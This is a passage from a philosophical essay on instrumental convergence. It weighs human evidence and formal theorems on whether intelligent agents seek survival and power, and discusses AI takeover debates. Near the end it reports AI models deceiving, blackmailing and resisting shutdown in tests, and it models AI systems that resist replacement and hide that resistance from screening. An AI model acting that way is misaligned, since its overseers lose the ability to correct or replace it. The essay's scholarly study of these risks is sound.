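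There is much more evidence on survival. *Intelligence in youth and all-cause-mortality* (Calvin et al., 2011) combined 16 studies that gave intelligence tests to more than 1.1 million young people and then followed them for 17 to 69 years. About 22,000 of them died. A score one standard deviation higher was associated with a 24 percent lower risk of death during the study. Adjusting for parents' social class barely changed this association, but adjusting for people's own social class as adults reduced it by 34 percent, and adjusting for their education reduced it by 54 percent.

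How far this supports the reply depends on why clever people live longer. If they take their tablets, give up smoking and understand what the doctor tells them, they are acting on an instrumental reason that others miss. If they have safer jobs, the jobs may explain the difference, although choosing a safer job could have been part of a plan. A high intelligence score might also be a sign of a healthy body. Arden and colleagues (2016) found in three groups of twins that genes accounted for most of the link between intelligence and lifespan. That fits the healthy-body explanation, but it doesn't exclude good decisions, since genes could affect lifespan through people's choices.

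The connection extends to suicide. Gunnell, Magnusson and Rasmussen (2005) followed 987,308 Swedish men who had taken intelligence tests at about eighteen, and those with lower scores were more likely to kill themselves later. Clearer thinking may help some people find a way through a crisis. But undiagnosed mental illness can also lower test scores, and it is hard to separate the two explanations in a study like this.

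These findings are all averages, but the exceptions that trouble the thesis are individuals with particular goals. We can't infer from a 24 percent lower risk of death whether clever people are less willing to die for a child or a country. Researchers could investigate this by giving the same participants the budget decisions of Choi and colleagues, the trolley problems of Swann and colleagues, and the lotteries of Bain and Bongiorno. If people who made consistent budget decisions were as likely as the others to jump in front of the trolley and to stop at $10 million, irrationality would be a poor explanation of either choice.

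Whalley and Deary (2001), in *Longitudinal cohort study of childhood IQ and survival up to age 76*, traced 2,230 people born in 1921 who had taken an intelligence test at school in Aberdeen when they were eleven. A child who scored 15 points lower than another was only 79 percent as likely to be alive at 76. But the men who died on active service in the Second World War had relatively high scores. The armed forces may have picked clever recruits for dangerous work such as flying, and some of the men had no choice about serving. Still, any who volunteered for that work probably understood the odds at least as well as the classmates who outlived them.

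## How common exceptions must be before the thesis fails

Some people who give up a convergent goal seem to be thinking clearly, so the thesis has exceptions. Bostrom's wording allows for them, but he doesn't say how many would refute the thesis or which agents to count.

Whether a claim about "most" people or agents is true can depend on which population it covers. "Most people have a passport with them" may be true in the departure lounge and false in the town outside. Similarly, "most agents want to survive" could be about people alive today, the AI systems that companies might build, or every mind that could exist.

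Because nobody can survey all possible minds, theorists imagine picking an agent's goals at random and work out what that agent would do.

### One outcome against several

Suppose a woman wins a raffle and can choose either an opera ticket or a voucher that she can exchange for a circus or theatre ticket. We know nothing about her tastes, so we treat the values she puts on the three evenings as independent draws from the same distribution, with no ties. Each evening is then equally likely to be her favourite, so the voucher is her best choice with probability 2/3, even though we don't know which ticket she would exchange it for.

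The same reasoning works for any number of evenings. If one choice leads to a single outcome and another keeps *n* outcomes open, each of the *n* + 1 outcomes has the same chance of being the best, so the second choice is best with probability *n*/(*n* + 1). A voucher for nine shows would be best with probability 0.9, and one for 99 shows with probability 0.99. If we treat death as a single outcome and life as keeping a great many open, nearly all agents with random goals would choose to live.

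The calculation assumes that the voucher costs nothing and that the woman chooses the show herself. If the box office picked for her, and high and low values were equally common, the voucher would beat the opera only half the time. The calculation also assumes that the values are independent. If all nine shows were versions of the same musical and she valued them equally, the voucher would again beat the opera only half the time, and adding ninety more versions wouldn't change that.

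### Shuffling the rewards

Thornley's theorem about the shutdown button does not establish whether more agents would prefer to be shut down or to keep running. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) use counting to try to answer this kind of question.

Turner and colleagues model the agent's surroundings as a Markov decision process with a finite number of states, actions that move the agent between them (sometimes with random results), and a reward for each state. A discount rate makes later rewards count for less. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that earns the most total discounted reward. When they write that optimal policies "tend to" take an action, they mean that the action is optimal for most reward functions.

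In their main example, an agent can enter a room on the left, enter a room on the right, or shut down for good. Each room has two spots. On the right the agent can stay in either spot or move between them, but on the left it can stay in only one. So everything the agent could do on the left has a counterpart on the right, but not the other way round. Thorstad restates the relevant theorem, which covers two actions that lead to separate regions the agent can't reach in any other way. If one region contains a copy of everything the agent could do in the other, entering the larger region is optimal at least as often as entering the smaller one. Going right is therefore optimal at least as often as going left, and going left is optimal at least as often as shutting down.

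Because there are infinitely many reward functions, Turner and colleagues define "at least as often" by comparing the different ways of shuffling the same rewards among the states. For example, an agent might value shutdown at 10 and the two outcomes it could reach by staying on at 4 and 1. There are six ways to assign these three numbers to the three outcomes. Shutdown gets the 10 in two of them, and staying on is better in the other four. The proportion favoring staying on is again 2/3, as it would be for any three different numbers.

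The theorem assumes that the agent acts optimally, and people don't. A chapter of Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the theory to learned policies. The theorem also assumes that the agent's goal is a sum of rewards for being in particular states. A man who wants to keep a promise to his dead brother cares about how the present relates to the past, which is awkward to express as rewards for individual states.

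Turner and colleagues define an agent's power in a state as, roughly, how well it could do from there, averaged over a range of possible reward functions. If rewards are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, permanent shutdown has a power of 1/2 and the right-hand room has a power of 2/3. But the ranking depends on which reward functions go into the average. They point out that if the only reward comes from being shut down, shutdown is the most powerful state. Death could rank highest in much the same way for Williams's heroine, who wants nothing more from life.

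Thorstad shows how much depends on the way we divide up the outcomes. He replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can never leave and where it only does harmless things such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of both rooms, and the theorem implies that agents will tend to go there. That would mean we could make a dangerous machine harmless by telling it about Dreamland. A defender can reply that a clever agent would treat the different ways of counting sheep as much the same. Thorstad has some sympathy with this reply, but if it is right, the number of states was never a good guide to what the agent would do. The example of the raffle winner with 99 versions of the same musical has the same problem.

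### When goals are not random

Thorstad also objects that we learn little about an agent by shuffling its values. He values helping an old lady across the road at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers would make him a robber, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have become one. He then adds blackmailing her at −150 and murdering her at −500. If we shuffled all four numbers at random, a crime would have the highest value three times in four. But adding crimes to the list doesn't make the old lady any less safe with him.

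Human goals are not random in this way. People have similar brains and upbringings, and most love their children and dislike pain. Such goals can raise the figures as well as lower them. For example, most people value being alive for its own sake, so they choose life even when they have few plans for it.

Suppose a share *q* of agents want the single outcome most, and the rest have random goals. The share that keeps its options open is then (1 − *q*) × *n*/(*n* + 1), which falls to one half when *q* reaches (*n* − 1)/(2*n*).

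| Outcomes kept open | Share choosing them if all goals are random | Share devoted to the single outcome that brings this down to half |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67% | 25% |
| 9 | 90% | 44% |
| 99 | 99% | 49% |

If "many" meant "most", the thesis could therefore be true despite a large number of exceptions. In a simple choice between life and death, people devoted to death would have to make up nearly half the population to refute it, and there are far fewer than that. But most of Bain and Bongiorno's participants turned down the largest prize in every country, so it is false that most people want all the wealth they can get, though most still want more.

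The right threshold depends on the purpose, and it is not always half. Tarsney remarks that a 50 percent chance that the first superintelligent AI agent would seek power would be more than enough reason to worry. A safety engineer can take a tendency seriously at one in a hundred, but predicting what a neighbour will do tomorrow requires much better odds.

### What random desires favour

Gallow accepts, for the sake of argument, that we know nothing about what a superintelligent agent wants. For any two acts with different expected consequences, infinitely many possible desires favour one act and infinitely many favour the other, so listing examples can't settle the debate. He therefore has to assign probabilities to the possible desires.

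A number represents how much Sia likes each way the world could turn out. Gallow assumes that this number has the same expected value for every possible world, that it is equally likely to fall above or below that average, and that how much Sia likes one world is independent of how much she likes another. Under these assumptions, when Sia makes a single choice between two acts, she is equally likely to prefer either one.

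Biases appear when Sia has more than two acts to choose from, or when one choice leads to another. She is more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance. For example, she might have to choose between one certain outcome and two coin tosses, each between a different pair of outcomes. The value of a coin toss is the average of its two outcomes' values, so it is less likely than the certain outcome to be very good or very bad. If her desires follow a normal distribution, the certain outcome is her best choice about 37 percent of the time, and each coin toss about 32 percent.

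She also favours acts that give her more choices later. In one of Gallow's examples, she sees a different prize each day and can take it, which ends the game, or wait. With ten prizes, waiting on the first day keeps nine outcomes open, as in the raffle. The first prize is her favourite only one time in ten, so if nothing else matters to her, she waits with probability 0.9.

The last bias is towards Sia keeping her desires. If she lets them change, her new desires will make her pick a particular option later. If she keeps them, she can pick whichever of two options she now prefers. She is comparing one outcome with the better of two others, so if the three values are independent draws from the same distribution, she keeps her desires with probability 2/3.

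Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, cognitive enhancement, better technology or more resources. He describes a game in which the option that can lead to more choices later also risks death. An agent called Sia can stay safe, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one in six chance of death. If she lives, she gets the same choice again. Most complete plans for this game begin with roulette, because staying safe leaves nothing more to decide. Sia would therefore probably play if she picked a plan at the start and stuck to it, and nothing else distinguished the plans.

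People protect their lives with great care but let many of their values drift, whereas agents with random desires would reliably tend only to protect their values. This difference is a good reason not to treat people as random agents.

A commenter on Gallow's draft thought he had asked the wrong question. If nine out of ten plans begin with building a better tool, and each plan is equally likely to be the best, there is a 90% chance that the best plan begins with the tool. This is true even if any one plan is as likely to beat any other as to lose to it. The commenter described a world in which better technology made every later action ten times as effective, and expected most random agents to improve their technology first.

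Gallow replied that two biases work against each other in such a case. More plans begin with the powerful step, but those plans may leave more to chance, and he didn't know which bias would be stronger. The commenter answered that we could set up the world so that neither bias applied and the better tools would still be an advantage. This seems right for worlds where tools work as described and take few resources. But it shifts the argument from agents' desires to their surroundings, and Gallow sees no natural way to pick surroundings at random.

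### Agents close to absolute power

Tarsney assumes less about how we draw an agent's goals. He requires only that every outcome is equally likely to get a given value, that we rule out no set of values in advance, and that the agent isn't indifferent between all outcomes. In his simplest sense, an agent has more power when it can bring about everything it could before and something else. An agent with randomly drawn goals is more likely than not to choose more power of this kind. If the extra power lets the agent improve on its old position in every direction, the agent will almost certainly choose that power.

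Survival nearly always counts as greater power on this definition, because a living agent can usually do nothing and get whatever its death would have brought about. The parent at the flooded cellar is an exception, because staying out can't give her child the same chance as going in.

Many real choices don't fit the definition, because each option lets the agent do something that the other doesn't. Suppose a trainee teacher will go to one of four schools. She can strike one school off the list and have a 1/3 chance of each of the others, or she can name a favourite, which gives her a 1/2 chance of that school and a 1/6 chance of each of the others. If she would be happy anywhere except one dreadful school, striking it off makes her certain to be happy, while naming a favourite gives her a 5/6 chance. If she would be happy at only one school, naming it gives her a 1/2 chance of being happy,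 while striking off another gives her a 1/3 chance. We can't say which option gives her more power until we know what she wants. Tarsney uses a choice like this to prove that no complete ranking of situations by power could predict what random agents will tend to choose.

The problem shrinks as an agent gets closer to absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. A teacher who could decide where to work would have no use for either option. No agent that maximises expected utility could do better than absolute power, and near-absolute power would be nearly as attractive. So convergence is more informative about agents with a good chance of gaining such power, unless they already expect to do very well without it or would have to give up a great deal to get it.

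No human has been able to have everything they wanted at once. Tarsney contrasts agents that could with people in today's world, where even the most powerful have rivals, and pursuing power is risky and can rule out a quiet private life. Diocletian gave up an empire, but ruling it had never given him both the private life and the frontiers he wanted, so his example is weak evidence about such agents. People who seek office are also weak evidence, because some of them want it for the ceremonies rather than as a means to other goals.

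### Compared with what?

All these calculations treat a means as useful if it makes success more likely. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin asks what we are comparing it with. If we compare it with doing nothing, an obvious choice, then doing nothing can never count as useful, even when it guarantees success. For example, a job applicant may be certain to get the post unless he does something further, such as emailing to ask about it.

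Sharadin finds similar problems with other fixed comparisons and concludes that an action promotes a goal only relative to a particular alternative. For example, taking the bus may help me arrive on time compared with walking, but not compared with taking a taxi.

Acquiring an extreme amount of resources rather than none would help with almost any goal, but few agents ever face that choice, especially if they can easily get a moderate amount. The fears about AI depend on whether extreme amounts are more useful than moderate ones, and Sharadin thinks that for a wide range of goals they aren't. For example, a man who wants a stick of gum from the corner shop is no better off with a million dollars than with one, and a man who wants to be middle class is worse off with a fortune.

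A defender could say that a million dollars would help a little even with the gum, since the price might have gone up. That reason would be real but tiny. The defender could also point to open-ended goals, such as calculating more and more digits of pi, which could use any amount of energy and computing power. Sharadin answers that someone would then have to show that most goals are open-ended. He also distinguishes having a fortune from pursuing one, since he would gladly have many millions but would rather not pursue them.

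He also considers another account, on which an action promotes a goal by making the world more like the one the goal describes. On this account, owning more money wouldn't promote my goal of having a stick of gum, because it doesn't make the world any more like one where I have the gum. That is too strict, since a couple who save for a deposit are surely promoting their goal of owning a house, even though they own no more of a house until they buy it. Sharadin notes that supporters of the account usually combine it with one based on probability.

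Sharadin's point about comparisons fits the lottery results, where most people wanted a large prize but not the largest. But he accepts that refuting Bostrom would require a wide range of goals for which more is no better. These calculations don't measure how common such goals are among the agents we are likely to meet.

### Counting goals and counting agents

A means that helps with nearly every goal may still not help nearly every agent. Thorstad points out that the usual argument for convergence considers each goal separately, but an agent has to weigh all its goals together.

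Suppose everyone in a village has ten goals. Robbing the bank would help with nine of them, such as mending the roof and visiting Venice. The tenth is to avoid being a thief, and it matters more to each villager than the other nine combined. Nobody robs the bank, even though robbery would help with 90 percent of the villagers' goals.

Having several goals can also strengthen the prediction. Suppose each villager has five goals of equal weight, and a modest pay rise independently has a 0.9 chance of helping with each goal and a 0.1 chance of hindering it by the same amount. The rise would hinder at least one goal for about 41 percent of villagers. But it would help with at least three of the five for about 99 percent, so nearly everyone should take it, compared with 90 percent if each villager had only one goal.

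The argument from sets of goals weakens the thesis most where many agents share a weighty goal that conflicts with the same means. Many people have goals that conflict with robbery, murder and conquest, but far fewer have goals that conflict with seeing a doctor or earning a salary. Human cases show how often one commitment overrides a useful means, which we couldn't learn by counting single goals. But they don't show whether other kinds of agent would have the same commitments.

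### Humans as a sample of possible minds

Bostrom places all human minds in a small cluster within the space of possible minds. He thinks the philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill may seem about as different as two people can be only because we judge by the differences we are used to. In a passage that Gallow quotes, Yudkowsky puts all humans in "a tiny little circle" in one corner of a map of possible minds.

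If that is right, we can learn much less about agents in general from human exceptions. A visitor who met only Amish people couldn't learn from them what share of the world's people drive cars, however many he met. Similarly, we can't infer from the successionists, martyrs and contented lottery players what share of possible minds would give up power or survival.

A large sample may add little information if its members' answers are correlated. If any two people's answers have a correlation of *r*, a standard formula from survey statistics shows that we learn no more about the average than we would from 1/*r* independent answers, however many people we ask. A billion people would then give us about as much information as five independent minds if the correlation were 0.2, and as much as two if it were 0.5. Nobody knows the correlation for people compared with all possible minds, but it must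 be high if human minds are as tightly clustered as Bostrom thinks.

Humans are a small and unusual sample of possible minds, which weakens the human evidence for the thesis as much as the evidence against it. Billions of people look after their health and save money, but natural selection gave their ancestors a strong attachment to life whatever else they wanted. A defender who dismisses Diocletian's abdication because human minds are unusual can't then cite people who save money as support.

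Evolution may explain why some people accept death as well as why most fear it, if selection favoured people who would die for their children or their group. A mind without that history might lack the devotion as well as the fear. This would weaken the argument that, because people sometimes accept death or turn down power despite their evolutionary history, minds without it might do so more often.

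Either side could reply that humans are the only generally intelligent agents anyone has observed for long, so we have to start with them. Calculations about random goals rest on no observed agents at all. This is a good reason to study people closely, and some of what we learn doesn't depend on how typical they are. For example, one person who reasons well and has no use for a longer life shows that such an agent is possible.

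Studying people also lets us test steps in the argument that the theorems assume. We can see whether people who know that money would be useful go on to seek it, and how much more they want once they have some. If they often stop early for reasons that would apply to any agent with several goals and limited time, we have some reason to expect other agents to do the same. We have much less reason if they stop because they miss their children. But humans are only one kind of agent, so even careful study of them can't show how common such exceptions are among agents in general.

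## Whether AI systems would resemble these people

People will build only a small fraction of the minds that could exist. The AI systems that companies build learn first from a huge amount of human writing, so they may be more like people than a mind with random goals would be. If so, people who die for others or turn down power are better evidence about AI than about intelligent agents in general.

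### Amodei's essay

In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, considers two extreme views of whether powerful AI systems would try to take over. The first is that they wouldn't, because companies train them to do what people ask, and they have no more source of dangerous impulses than a robot vacuum cleaner does. Amodei thinks the evidence already refutes this view, since developers have seen their models deceive, blackmail and cheat.

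On the second view, AI systems will inevitably seek power. Amodei describes a version of instrumental convergence that arises from training. A company trains a model on many tasks, such as writing an app or designing a drug. Gaining power helps with many of them, and the model generalizes this to new tasks, either by seeking power for its own sake or by working out each time that power would help.

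He thinks this view mistakes a vague argument about incentives for a proof. It assumes that models are "monomaniacally focused on a single, coherent, narrow goal" and coldly work out the means to it. Anthropic's researchers have found that models are messier than this, and pick up a wide range of humanlike motives and characters, which he calls "personas", from human writing. Later training seems mostly to select among these personas. It can also teach a model how to do a task, so that the model doesn't have to work out the means for itself or consider whether gaining power would help.

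This would make AI systems more like people, but Amodei isn't entirely reassured by that. A model might learn from science fiction that AI systems rebel. It might decide that people deserve to die because they eat animals, or come to believe that it is playing a video game whose aim is to eliminate everyone else. It might also take on the character of someone who enjoys power, as some people enjoy the idea of being an evil mastermind. An unusual belief, which can lead a woman to stop paying into her pension, could also lead an agent to seize control. Amodei concludes that the risk of disaster is real, though disaster isn't inevitable, or even probable from first principles.

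### Reasoning from outcomes and trained habits

One commenter on the essay replied that instrumental convergence describes much of the world outside AI, including markets, biology and computer security. The commenter thought that if it doesn't help predict what current models do, that is because they aren't very powerful yet. A system that never converged on seeking power would, in the commenter's view, be too weak to do what its makers wanted. Even if one were strong enough, someone else could build a stronger one that did seek power, probably without much extra work.

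A second commenter read Amodei differently, as accepting that AI systems will have incentives to seek power but denying that these must become their strongest motivation. Many capable people have such incentives without being driven mainly by them. The commenter imagined asking a very good programming agent for a piece of software. The agent might see that taking over the world would improve its chances of finishing the job, and still spend all its effort thinking about code.

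The second commenter explained how this could happen by distinguishing two ways of thinking. An agent that reasons from outcomes looks for the action most likely to bring the software into existence, and notices that taking over the world is one option. An agent with trained habits of thought does the kind of thing that has produced good code before. It may follow the argument for taking over the world and find no mistake in it, but its training hasn't made it care. People often react to clever arguments this way.

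The commenter added that people use both ways of thinking. They couldn't have reached the Moon without working out how to get there. But research on expertise suggests that experts in an established field mostly recognize the right action at once, while novices try to reason it out and often get it wrong.

The first commenter argued that the novices' failures tell us little about how powerful it is to reason from outcomes, because people fail for many reasons. We would learn more from settings where competition is fierce and success has no ceiling. The commenter granted that there might be a way to build AI systems that don't reason like this, and that current training might not produce such reasoning for a while. But in the commenter's view, the power of such reasoning is a fact about the world and doesn't depend on how engineers build a particular system.

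Systems without convergent goals seem capable enough for much of what people want, contrary to the claim that they would be too weak to be useful. An agent that thinks only about accounting can write an excellent accounting program. It is more plausible that a rival that seeks power could be stronger, since it can use every means that a restrained agent uses and more. But then the danger comes from people building the rival, and the second commenter pointed out that this is a different argument from the one Amodei was answering.

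Fierce competition is also a poor test of whether ability makes agents want power, because it removes agents who don't want it, as the trading floor does. Still, the second commenter wouldn't have risked building a generally intelligent system by relying on trained habits alone.

### One goal or many

The word "monomaniacally" annoyed people who expect AI systems to seek power. In *On the Adolescence of Technology* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz calls the passage a straw man. He argues that power is useful for any goal it doesn't directly contradict, whether an agent has one goal or a complicated set. He also expects the psychological complexity of current models to fade as they improve, because he thinks it compensates for their limitations.

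In an answer quoted in a comment on Mowshowitz's essay, Yudkowsky says he talks about a machine that wants only paperclips because that example is easier to explain. He says a machine that also wanted staples and giant mechanical clocks would behave the same way.

The comment also argues that an agent with many goals could end up looking single-minded. Suppose an agent divides its resources between gardens and clocks, and values *x* units spent on gardens at ln *x* and *y* units spent on clocks at 2√*y*. It does best when one more unit would bring the same benefit in either place, which happens when 1/*x* = 1/√*y*, or *x* = √*y*. With 110 units, it spends 10 on gardens and 100 on clocks. With 1,001,000 units, it spends 1,000 on gardens and a million on clocks, so the gardens' share falls from 9 percent to 0.1 percent.

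But the agent now devotes a hundred times as much to gardens as before. If it cared about people the way it cares about gardens, they might live very well on a tenth of a percent of a vast supply. The example should worry us mainly if the agent's goals leave people out.

In the online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a superintelligent system with anything from a hundred to ten million strange preferences, none of which would be best satisfied by happy, free humans. They argue that the system would probably want to survive whatever its preferences were, and would want resources for any it could never fully satisfy.

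A complicated mind, with many preferences, is more likely to have at least one that is open-ended. If each preference independently has a 1 percent chance of being open-ended, an agent with ten preferences has about a 10 percent chance of having at least one such preference, and an agent with a thousand is almost certain to. So the complexity that makes Amodei doubt the simple story of instrumental convergence could make an AI system more likely to seek resources.

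People have complicated minds too, and many of them have an open-ended wish, such as an end to all disease. Hardly any try to take over the world to achieve it, and not only because they would fail. Thorstad, for example, wouldn't rob a bank just because there was another good use for the money. So Yudkowsky seems right that the number of things an agent wants doesn't matter, but whether it objects to some ways of getting them matters a great deal. Yudkowsky and Soares grant that a superintelligent system could care deeply about humans, but they don't expect companies to produce one by racing ahead with current methods.

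### Why people hold back

The AI researcher Steven Byrnes also expects future AI systems to be ruthless, but he thinks anyone who expects this has to explain why humans mostly aren't. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* (2025), he rejects the answer that people just aren't clever or reflective enough. His own explanation is an innate part of the brain's reward system that he calls "Approval Reward".

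Byrnes thinks the brain learns by reinforcement, with built-in signals that make pain bad and eating when hungry good. Another of these signals, Approval Reward, makes us feel good when someone we are dealing with is pleased with us, and bad when she isn't. The feeling spreads to situations where we only imagine what she would think, which is why people take pride in keeping a rule when nobody is watching. Byrnes contrasts this with a robot whose owner secretly presses a reward button whenever he notices it following the rules. Byrnes thinks the robot would come to want its owner to notice it following the rules, and would have no objection to deceiving him.

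This could explain why people do so little to protect their values. Byrnes expects agents without Approval Reward to protect their goals for Bostrom's reason, but he thinks people's wishes about their own desires mostly come from Approval Reward. People want the desires that would impress their friends and idols, so they are content to change if their friends admire people who grow and change. On this account, the violinist isn't alarmed that she might lose interest in her sonatas, because nobody she admires would think less of her for it.

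Byrnes also thinks Approval Reward keeps most people from carrying out ruthless long-term plans. He suspects that a man who saves for a car enjoys saving from the start because he is proud of it, rather than merely putting up with it for the sake of the car. People rarely begin a long plan that nobody they know would admire, and they distrust anyone who does. When someone takes a well-paid job to give the money away, others often assume he really wants the status. If Byrnes is right, many people who don't scheme for power have never considered what power could do for them, because they would feel ashamed of scheming.

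The theory is speculative, and Byrnes describes the brain cells responsible as hypothetical. It also risks explaining too much, because imagined approval counts and anyone can be an idol, so we could find an admirer for almost any sacrifice or refusal. A better test would be whether people who care little about approval guard their goals more closely and seek power more readily. Byrnes says sociopaths are a bit like this in certain ways, but they are often impulsive too, which would make the comparison hard to interpret.

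Whether human restraint is reassuring about AI therefore depends on whether AI systems will have something like Approval Reward. Byrnes's answer depends on how they are built. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, learn by imitating people and so behave to some extent as if they had it. Pessimists think this behaviour is fake or fragile and will break down as the models become more powerful. Byrnes doesn't take sides, because he doesn't expect language models to lead to general intelligence. If general intelligence comes instead from agents that learn mainly by reinforcement, he thinks they will lack Approval Reward unless programmers deliberately put it in, and nobody yet knows how. An idealised agent that maximises a utility function would not have it either.

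Today's leading models fall somewhere between the first two kinds. Companies train them to imitate human writing and then use reinforcement learning to make them better at tasks. If Byrnes is right, the comparison with humans becomes less reassuring the more a system's training rewards results alone.

### Objecting to actions

An AI system might not have to be much like a person to be safe. Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, discusses Yudkowsky and Soares's argument that current training produces a tangle of alien drives. They think that a system with such drives would most want a world that is worthless to humans, and that a superintelligent one would get what it wanted. (Carlsmith was about to start a job at Anthropic, but says he was speaking only for himself.)

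Carlsmith isn't sure that AI systems' drives would be alien. Natural selection couldn't aim human motives directly at spreading genes, because nobody had the concept of genetic fitness until recently. A language model learns early on what honesty and helpfulness are, so training can use those concepts. But a system can have the concept of honesty without being honest, and he thinks it's quite plausible that AI systems' motives will remain strange in important ways.

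Even then, he argues, strange motives are most dangerous in an agent that reshapes the world according to its own long-term goals. Such an agent's goals would need to be almost exactly right. An agent that follows instructions and refuses to go rogue can have much odder motives, because its safety depends on what it is willing to do rather than on what future it would like. Its reasons for refusing could be very peculiar, provided they still hold when it has something to gain by going rogue.

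Carlsmith compares such systems to image classifiers, which make some mistakes that no human would make but can still be reliable enough for practical use. He also complains that people who worry about AI often treat every case of bad behaviour as evidence that the problem is hard, but don't treat good behaviour as evidence that it is easier. Armstrong and colleagues made a similar complaint about Omohundro's use of human evidence.

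The safety Carlsmith hopes for would come from AI systems acting in ways that aren't guided by outcomes, like the customer who hands back the extra change. The extinction advocate who refuses to use force is a closer parallel, but nobody has given him real power, so his refusal is untested.

Carlsmith has similar worries about AI. An agent with some long-term goals of its own might look for a plan close to the forbidden one that its scruples still allow. Strange motives are also harder to predict in new situations, and a system has to behave well the first time it has a real chance to seize control. Carlsmith is more hopeful than Yudkowsky and Soares that this approach could work, but he thinks relying on it in systems smarter than humans would be extremely dangerous.

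### Systems without a survival drive

Some writers think AI systems won't seek survival because nothing has given them a drive to survive. LeCun and Zador attributed animals' survival instinct to natural selection, and Heylighen develops this idea in detail in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026). A living thing has to keep rebuilding itself from food and energy or it dies. Natural selection removed creatures that failed to pursue what they needed, and Heylighen traces human values to this process.

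A language model has nothing comparable at stake. If the electricity failed, it would stop and do nothing to get the power back. Its goals come from the people who use it, and developers and customers choose models that are useful to them. Heylighen thinks this makes AI systems servile rather than domineering. He worries more about chatbots that flatter people and encourage their delusions.

This is a good reason not to expect a basic urge to survive, but Bostrom's argument doesn't rely on one. Heylighen grants that a model can form its own goals as long as they are subordinate to the goal a user gives it. Subordinate goals are instrumental goals, and staying switched on could be one of them.

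He also objects to convergence more directly. Real situations have too many possible outcomes for any machine to calculate the value of each. He concludes that an intelligence without values to tell it what is relevant would be unable to decide what to do, and that this rules out the usual account of convergent goals. But people can't do the calculation either, and they still know that money will be useful. In tests, some current models have resisted shutdown. Clearer instructions can remove the resistance, so Thorstad doubts that it is strong evidence of how AI systems would behave when much more was at stake.

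### Whether more capable models are more coherent

Amodei says that AI systems behave more coherently over long periods as they become more capable, because longer tasks require it. Experimental results are mixed, partly because researchers have measured different things and called them all coherence.

Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, repeatedly asked language models to choose between two outcomes and checked how well the choices fitted a single scale of value. The choices of larger and more capable models fitted better and contained fewer cycles of preference like the one that kept the driver circling through Palo Alto and Berkeley.

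The AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein had suggested the opposite in 2023, that more intelligent agents behave less coherently. He called this the "hot mess" theory. He asked some scientists to rank various animals, people, institutions and AI models by intelligence, and asked others to rank them by coherence. Those ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. But these rankings were only opinions, and it is easier to notice contradictions in a person's behavior than in an insect's.

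In *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026), Hägele, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues gave models the same task many times and separated their errors into bias and variance. An archer who always hits ten centimetres to the left of the bullseye has only bias. An archer who hits ten centimetres to the left half the time and ten centimetres to the right the other half has the same average squared error, but all of it is variance. The researchers measured a model's incoherence by the share of its error that came from variance. Errors became more scattered the longer the models reasoned. Larger models were more coherent on easy tasks, but not reliably so on hard ones.

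The two sets of results can both be right. A model may rank outcomes consistently when asked and still go wrong in a different way each time it attempts a long task. The follow-up experiments make it seem less likely that today's models would pursue one wrong goal for months. But tasks that are hard for one generation of models are often easy for the next, and on easy tasks larger models were more coherent.

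None of these studies shows whether models will pursue convergent goals, since a coherent agent can want anything.

### When selection favours resistance

Even if most AI systems accepted replacement as readily as the most easygoing successionist, selection could eventually produce a population made up mostly of agents that protect themselves. Agents that resisted replacement, or got more copies of themselves running, would remain after the others were replaced, so the population could shift even if no individual agent changed. Mowshowitz makes a related argument that some instances of an AI system will become misaligned by default, and that this will make some of them fitter than the rest.

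Suppose one system in a thousand resists replacement, and in each round, resisters leave 1.1 copies for every copy that other systems leave. Resisters then become the majority after 73 rounds. If they leave twice as many copies as the others, they do so after ten.

This requires systems to differ in how readily they accept replacement and to pass their attitude on. A copied program would pass it on, but a new model that a company trains from scratch might not. There must also be enough rounds for a small advantage to add up.

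Resisting must also give systems an advantage, and often it wouldn't, because companies decide which systems to keep and would presumably prefer cooperative ones. If companies find and delete a fifth of the resisters in each round, the multiplier of 1.1 falls to 1.1 × 0.8 = 0.88, and the resisters die out. In this example, deleting more than one in eleven is enough. Farmers have bred docile cattle in a similar way, and Heylighen expects the market to produce servile chatbots.

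But people can only delete the resisters they recognise. A system that cooperates while someone is watching will pass, so careless screening could favour systems that hide their resistance. New resisters may also keep appearing. If one in a thousand of the other systems became a resister each round and the multiplier was 0.88, resisters would settle at a little under 1 percent of the population, or about 8,000 in a million systems.

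The selection argument is therefore most convincing where nobody controls which systems continue. This could happen if programs could copy themselves from computer to computer, or if rival companies or countries competed so hard that they kept whatever worked best, as the first commenter on Amodei's essay had in mind. A third commenter argued that agents interested only in power tend to win contests for power, since an agent that wants anything else has to divert some of its effort to it. Another replied that this depends on the work, because training can produce agents that imitate what has succeeded before when feedback comes quickly, and planning is more useful when results take a long time to arrive.

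If selection did work in this way, the prediction would come true for a different reason from the one Bostrom gives. The surviving agents might value survival for its own sake, as animals do, without having worked out that it helps with their other goals. AI systems have no evolutionary history like ours, as LeCun and Zador rightly say, but they could acquire one.

### People as proof that restraint is possible

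The human cases also give some grounds for hope. One counterexample is enough to refute the claim that any generally intelligent agent must put its own survival or power first, and there are many human ones. Some terminally ill people calmly ask for an assisted death, and George Washington gave up the presidency after two terms. Such people are generally intelligent, since they can learn a language, run a country or plan years ahead. Most of them have wanted to live and to have some influence, without putting those wishes above everything else.

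These people are also evidence against the claim that an agent without a strong drive for power would be too weak to be useful. The engineers who put people on the Moon spent years choosing each detail of the flight by its likely consequences, without trying to take control of the government that paid them. So an agent can plan very far ahead in one area without applying the same planning to everything else.

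These people show that an intelligent agent can accept death, replacement or the end of human values, but not that AI systems are likely to. Byrnes would add that human restraint comes from a part of the brain that engineers don't know how to reproduce. We also don't know whether that restraint would last if people became far more intelligent or gained anything close to what Tarsney calls absolute power, because neither has ever happened.

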